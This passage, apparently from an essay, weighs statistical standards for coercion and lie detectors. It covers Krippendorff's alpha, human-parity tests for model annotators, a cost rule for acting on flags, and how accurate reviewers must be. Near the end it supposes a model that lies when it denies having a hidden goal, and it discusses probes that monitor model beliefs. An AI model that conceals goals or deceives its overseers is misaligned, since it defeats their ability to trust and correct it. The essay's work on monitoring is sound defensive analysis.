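| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a way to judge how far data can be trusted "to represent something worthy of analysis". Krippendorff's cut-offs are meant to protect a study's readers from conclusions based on noise. They apply to a whole set of codes, and are little help in deciding whether to act on any one of them.

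Krippendorff advised a higher minimum where a mistaken conclusion would have serious consequences. But he couldn't derive one number from those consequences, because they depend on what people do with the data. Alpha also counts a missed threat and a false alarm as the same kind of disagreement. Suppose two detectors check 1,000 messages, 100 of them coercive. One misses 20 threats and raises no false alarms, while the other catches every threat and raises 20 false alarms. Their alphas are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.90, but a safety team would probably much prefer the second.

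*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 46 language models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, on 150 invented interviews in which refugees describe their unmet needs. Each model picked the main need from nine codes, such as food or physical safety. Two experienced coders had done the same with an alpha of 0.94, and a lead researcher had settled their disagreements. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, 32 models were reliable, six were tentative and eight were unreliable.

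The best of the models classed as unreliable had an alpha of 0.664, and one of those classed as tentative had 0.672. With 150 interviews, changing a single code moves alpha by about 0.008, so the difference between the two models is equivalent to coding about one interview differently.

The researchers looked closely at 14 of the reliable models, and 13 of them made a disproportionate share of their errors on physical safety. Six were also weak at recognising discrimination. When someone described being refused a service because of who they were, these models tended to code the service and miss the discrimination. One of the six still had an alpha of 0.88. If all nine codes were equally common, a model could miss every case of physical safety, get everything else right and still have an alpha of 0.87. Marston and colleagues therefore recommend closer human review of the categories where a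 wrong code would do the most damage.

### As good as another coder

Some researchers instead consider a model good enough if it disagrees with people no more than people disagree with each other. Coders make mistakes, so even a perfect detector would sometimes disagree with them, and this standard avoids requiring more agreement than such a detector could reach. The tests below were designed for language models that label text, but researchers could run them on a detector's flags in the same way.

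The best-known version comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough:

1. Leave out one person, and count how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does.
2. Count how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
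3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. If it is, the model wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Anna is one of three coders who label 100 messages. The model does at least as well as she does on 90 messages, and she does at least as well as the model on 92. She is slightly better, but the model still wins if it is given a margin of 15 percentage points. The suggested margins are 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. This seems backwards for oversight, because mistakes may do the most harm on tasks that need an expert.

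On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test, though sometimes only with a particular way of prompting. In one dataset, crowd workers chose among 16 possible relationships between two words and agreed with a kappa of 0.26. GPT-4o passed on this dataset, although it matched the workers' majority label only 38% of the time. In another, experts compared chatbot conversations and agreed with a kappa of 0.49. GPT-4o failed on that one, although it matched the majority 68% of the time. Part of the contrast comes from the number of options (16 against three) and the small size of the second dataset. Even so, GPT-4o's pass and fail results give the wrong impression of which dataset it labeled more accurately.

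In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace one human coder at a time with the model, recalculate alpha, and average the results. They then use an equivalence test, which must show that the change in alpha is smaller than a set margin. They base the margin on how much alpha differs between two separate groups of people. An ordinary significance test can't show that two groups are alike, because it may miss a difference simply for lack of data.

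| | Rating films | Judging political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini in one place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Did GPT-4o mini pass? | Yes | No |

GPT-4o mini failed on the political statements even though it left alpha almost unchanged, because the estimates were too noisy to establish equivalence. Random labels failed on both tasks, but on the political statements they came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. Their deciding p-value was 0.09, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o mini, and a pass requires less than 0.05. Random labels came this close because one person among 43 has little influence on alpha, and alpha was already so low (0.098) that it could not fall much.

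Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make the boldest claim for parity between models and human coders, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and coded 100 texts for it themselves, without training or discussion. Thirteen language models applied the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

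The results do suggest that these models are about as good as untrained coders with the same instructions. But the researchers' own alpha reached 0.667 for only three of the 14 concepts, and for emotive rhetoric it was −0.02. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, most of these codes would be unusable whoever had produced them. (Several of the concepts were rare, which lowers alpha even when people agree on most texts.)

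Improving the codebook raised agreement more than changing coders could. After the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for one concept, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They recoded the same texts, so practice may explain some of the gain. But several recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed with the researchers much better, at 0.54 to 0.64. So if coders barely agree about coercion, a developer should improve the codebook before testing whether a detector is as good as the coders.

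### When people barely agree

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the alternative annotator test that works even if different people labelled different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if, after allowing for sampling error, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha).

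We can use this rule to work out when random labels would pass. Three labels form three pairs, so if one label is random, two of the pairs agree only by chance and alpha falls to about a third of its value.

| Alpha among people | Alpha with one random label in three | Loss | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
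| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The loss equals the allowance at an alpha of about 0.13. Sampling error makes the practical limit slightly lower, and in the researchers' simulations random labels passed only when alpha was below 0.1. They advise using the test only if the human coders' alpha is at least 0.2. The online recruits described earlier, who checked whether AI agents' statements were false, had a kappa of 0.01. If enough statements were labelled that unreliably, a detector that flagged at random would pass the test.

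Calderon and colleagues point out that weak agreement between coders can also cause a good model to fail, because it makes the results noisier. They ask researchers to report the coders' agreement next to the result and to use a margin of 10 points or less when agreement is low.

The newer test seems to work well where people do agree. On one image dataset with trusted labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 pairings passed with the standard prompt. None passed on persuasion, the task closest to manipulation. People's agreement on that task had an alpha of 0.31, and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

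Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't reveal errors the model shares with people, so even a model that clearly passes may make them. Passing also means only that the model is about as good as one more person from the same group, and that person might not be good enough to decide whether to suspend somebody's account.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Decision theory offers a standard that starts from the consequences. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is real. Acting on it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Ignoring it risks missing a real case, with an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is better when the second is larger, which is the case when

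p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

C(miss) should include only the harm that acting would prevent. The table applies the rule to three possible responses, with invented costs.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the conversation | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The user gets a warning | 1 | 10 | 9% |
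| The user loses the account | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The detector from the previous section has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On a test set where half of the conversations contain coercion, its kappa against perfect human codes would be 0.94. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 contains coercion, its kappa would be 0.02, which Landis and Koch would call slight agreement, and about 0.94% of its flags would be correct. This precision is enough for the first response in the table, but not for the others.

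The detector could be very useful as a first filter. At five minutes each, reading a million conversations would take a reviewer about 83,000 hours. Reading only the 10,094 that the detector flags would take about 840 hours and still cover 95 of the 100 real cases. The reviewer would read about 105 false alarms for each real case found, which takes about nine hours, so the filter is worthwhile if finding a case is worth more than that time.

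The same flags couldn't justify a sanction. For every person the company rightly suspended, it would suspend 105 innocent ones. Many people would object to that even if the suspensions prevented as much harm as they caused, because the harm would fall on individuals who did nothing wrong.

The 0.94% is an average over all flags. A conversation that scores far above the detector's threshold may be much more likely to be coercive than one just above it, so a company could respond differently to each. To do this, it would have to know how often conversations at each score are coercive, which requires human coders to code conversations from its own traffic.

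### How good must the reviewers be?

The cost rule also applies to human reviewers. Suppose each reviewer correctly labels 90% of coercive conversations and 90% of non-coercive ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently. On a balanced set, two such reviewers would reach the kappa of 0.64 calculated earlier, which counts as substantial agreement. The table shows the results if they check the detector's 10,094 flags.

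| Who confirms the flag | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One reviewer | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two reviewers, both agreeing | 77 | 100 | 43% |
| Three reviewers, all agreeing | 69 | 10 | 87% |

With the invented costs above, even three reviewers who all agree wouldn't quite justify suspending an account. A single reviewer who was right 99% of the time would still confirm slightly more false alarms than real cases. Two such reviewers would have a kappa of 0.96 on a balanced set, so coders can exceed Krippendorff's 0.80 and still be too unreliable to justify punishing anyone.

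Real reviewers would probably do worse, because many false alarms resemble real cases and several people may misread the same one. Reviewers could do better by looking for new evidence, such as earlier messages or the recipient's account of what happened, instead of rereading the same text.

### Standards for four uses

The next table lists the evidence that four common uses require. Entries in italics are published rules or recommended methods. The rest follow from the cost rule and the arithmetic in this and earlier sections, and nobody has adopted them as formal standards.

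| Use | Statistic that matters | Minimum evidence | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases for review | Recall at the number of cases reviewers can read; precision | Coders have also read a sample of unflagged cases, and precision is above the cost rule's threshold. *Reviewers look hardest at categories where errors cost most.* | Real cases go unread, or reviewers waste their time. |
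| Estimating trends | Error in the estimated share, and whether it stays constant | *Coders reach an alpha of 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Trusted labels for a smaller sample correct the estimate.* Each period has its own random sample. | A change in topic or style looks like a change in coercion. |
| Automatic blocking | Precision at the blocking threshold, overall and for each group of users | Tests on harmless traffic show that the false positive rate is low enough for the cost rule. Users can appeal to a person. | Innocent people lose access. |
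| Evidence that a model is safe | Recall on every kind of misbehaviour that the claim covers | The detector has caught kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training. Claims about beliefs rest on more than coders' labels. | A developer releases a dangerous model. |

Krippendorff's cut-offs fit trends best, because a trend is a conclusion about a whole set of data. But even for trends, good agreement isn't enough, because coding errors can differ between the groups being compared, as they did in the interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) describes a correction, similar to prediction-powered inference, that uses a smaller set of trusted labels.

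Some messages may remain open to more than one reading. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, with ambiguous messages counted as a no for the low end and as a yes for the high end. If 50 of 1,000 messages are clearly coercive and another 30 are arguable, the coercive share is between 5% and 8%. If the next month's range is 6% to 9%, the codes don't show whether coercion has increased.

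Automatic blocking needs far more data than most detector studies have. With the invented costs for closing an account, at least 91% of flags would have to be correct. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real case and recall is 95%, the false positive rate would have to be below about one in 105,000. To show this, a developer would need to test the detector on around 316,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. A developer could instead block automatically only where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, for instance by delaying a message until somebody has read it.

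Pooled results can also hide problems with one group. Omar and colleagues used a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, with annotators from 13 demographic groups. Four language models passed the test on everyone's labels, but when they had to pass in each group separately, three failed with Latinx annotators. A company that blocks messages automatically should therefore check whether coders from different backgrounds agree with its detector about what counts as a threat.

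Safety claims depend on how much the absence of a flag should lower suspicion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. If the detector catches 95% of such lies and flags 1% of honest denials, an unflagged denial lowers the chance to about 0.6%. With the rates of the hidden-goal probe described earlier (a median of 40% of lies caught and 2% of honest denials flagged), the chance falls only to about 6%. A high kappa on familiar lies doesn't help, because the calculation depends on recall for the kind of lie this model might tell.

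### What if the detector sees more than the coders?

A developer might object that human agreement is the wrong standard for a detector that reads what a model believes. This objection is fair for the human-equivalence tests, because a detector that correctly flags a lie every coder misses will lower the group's agreement and may fail for that reason.

The cost rule doesn't have this problem, but it requires an estimate of how often such flags are correct. Suppose coders clear 200 conversations that the detector flagged. Investigators then look at evidence the coders didn't have, such as tool logs or records of the model's training, and find that the model lied in ten. Such a flag then has a 5% chance of being correct, so investigating more of them is worthwhile if missing a lie is over 19 times as bad as a needless investigation.

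If no evidence could ever confirm these flags, the developer can't estimate the probability the rule requires. Such a flag might still prompt someone to look for evidence, but it can't support a claim that the model lied.

### Does high agreement make a detector redundant?

A detector that agrees with coders is useful even though it may add nothing to their judgment of any single message, because no company can pay people to read a million conversations. A probe can also score an answer before it reaches the user. High agreement on a sample justifies using the detector on conversations that no coder will read.

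The objection is stronger if the company already has an LLM judge. Several of the best low-cost models in Haman's benchmark could code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars, and they matched 97% to 99% of the reference labels. Those labels required unanimous agreement among three other models, so the figure covers fairly clear cases and doesn't measure agreement with human coders. A detector that agrees closely with an LLM judge could replace it where speed or cost matters, but it may add little as a second check.

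Suppose the traffic contains 100 real cases, and the judge and the detector each catch 80. If 76 of those are the same cases, the two together catch 84. If their misses are unrelated, they catch about 96. To find out which is true, the company has to count how many real cases the detector finds among those the judge missed, because kappa with coders doesn't measure how much their misses overlap. It then has to weigh those additional cases against the extra false alarms.
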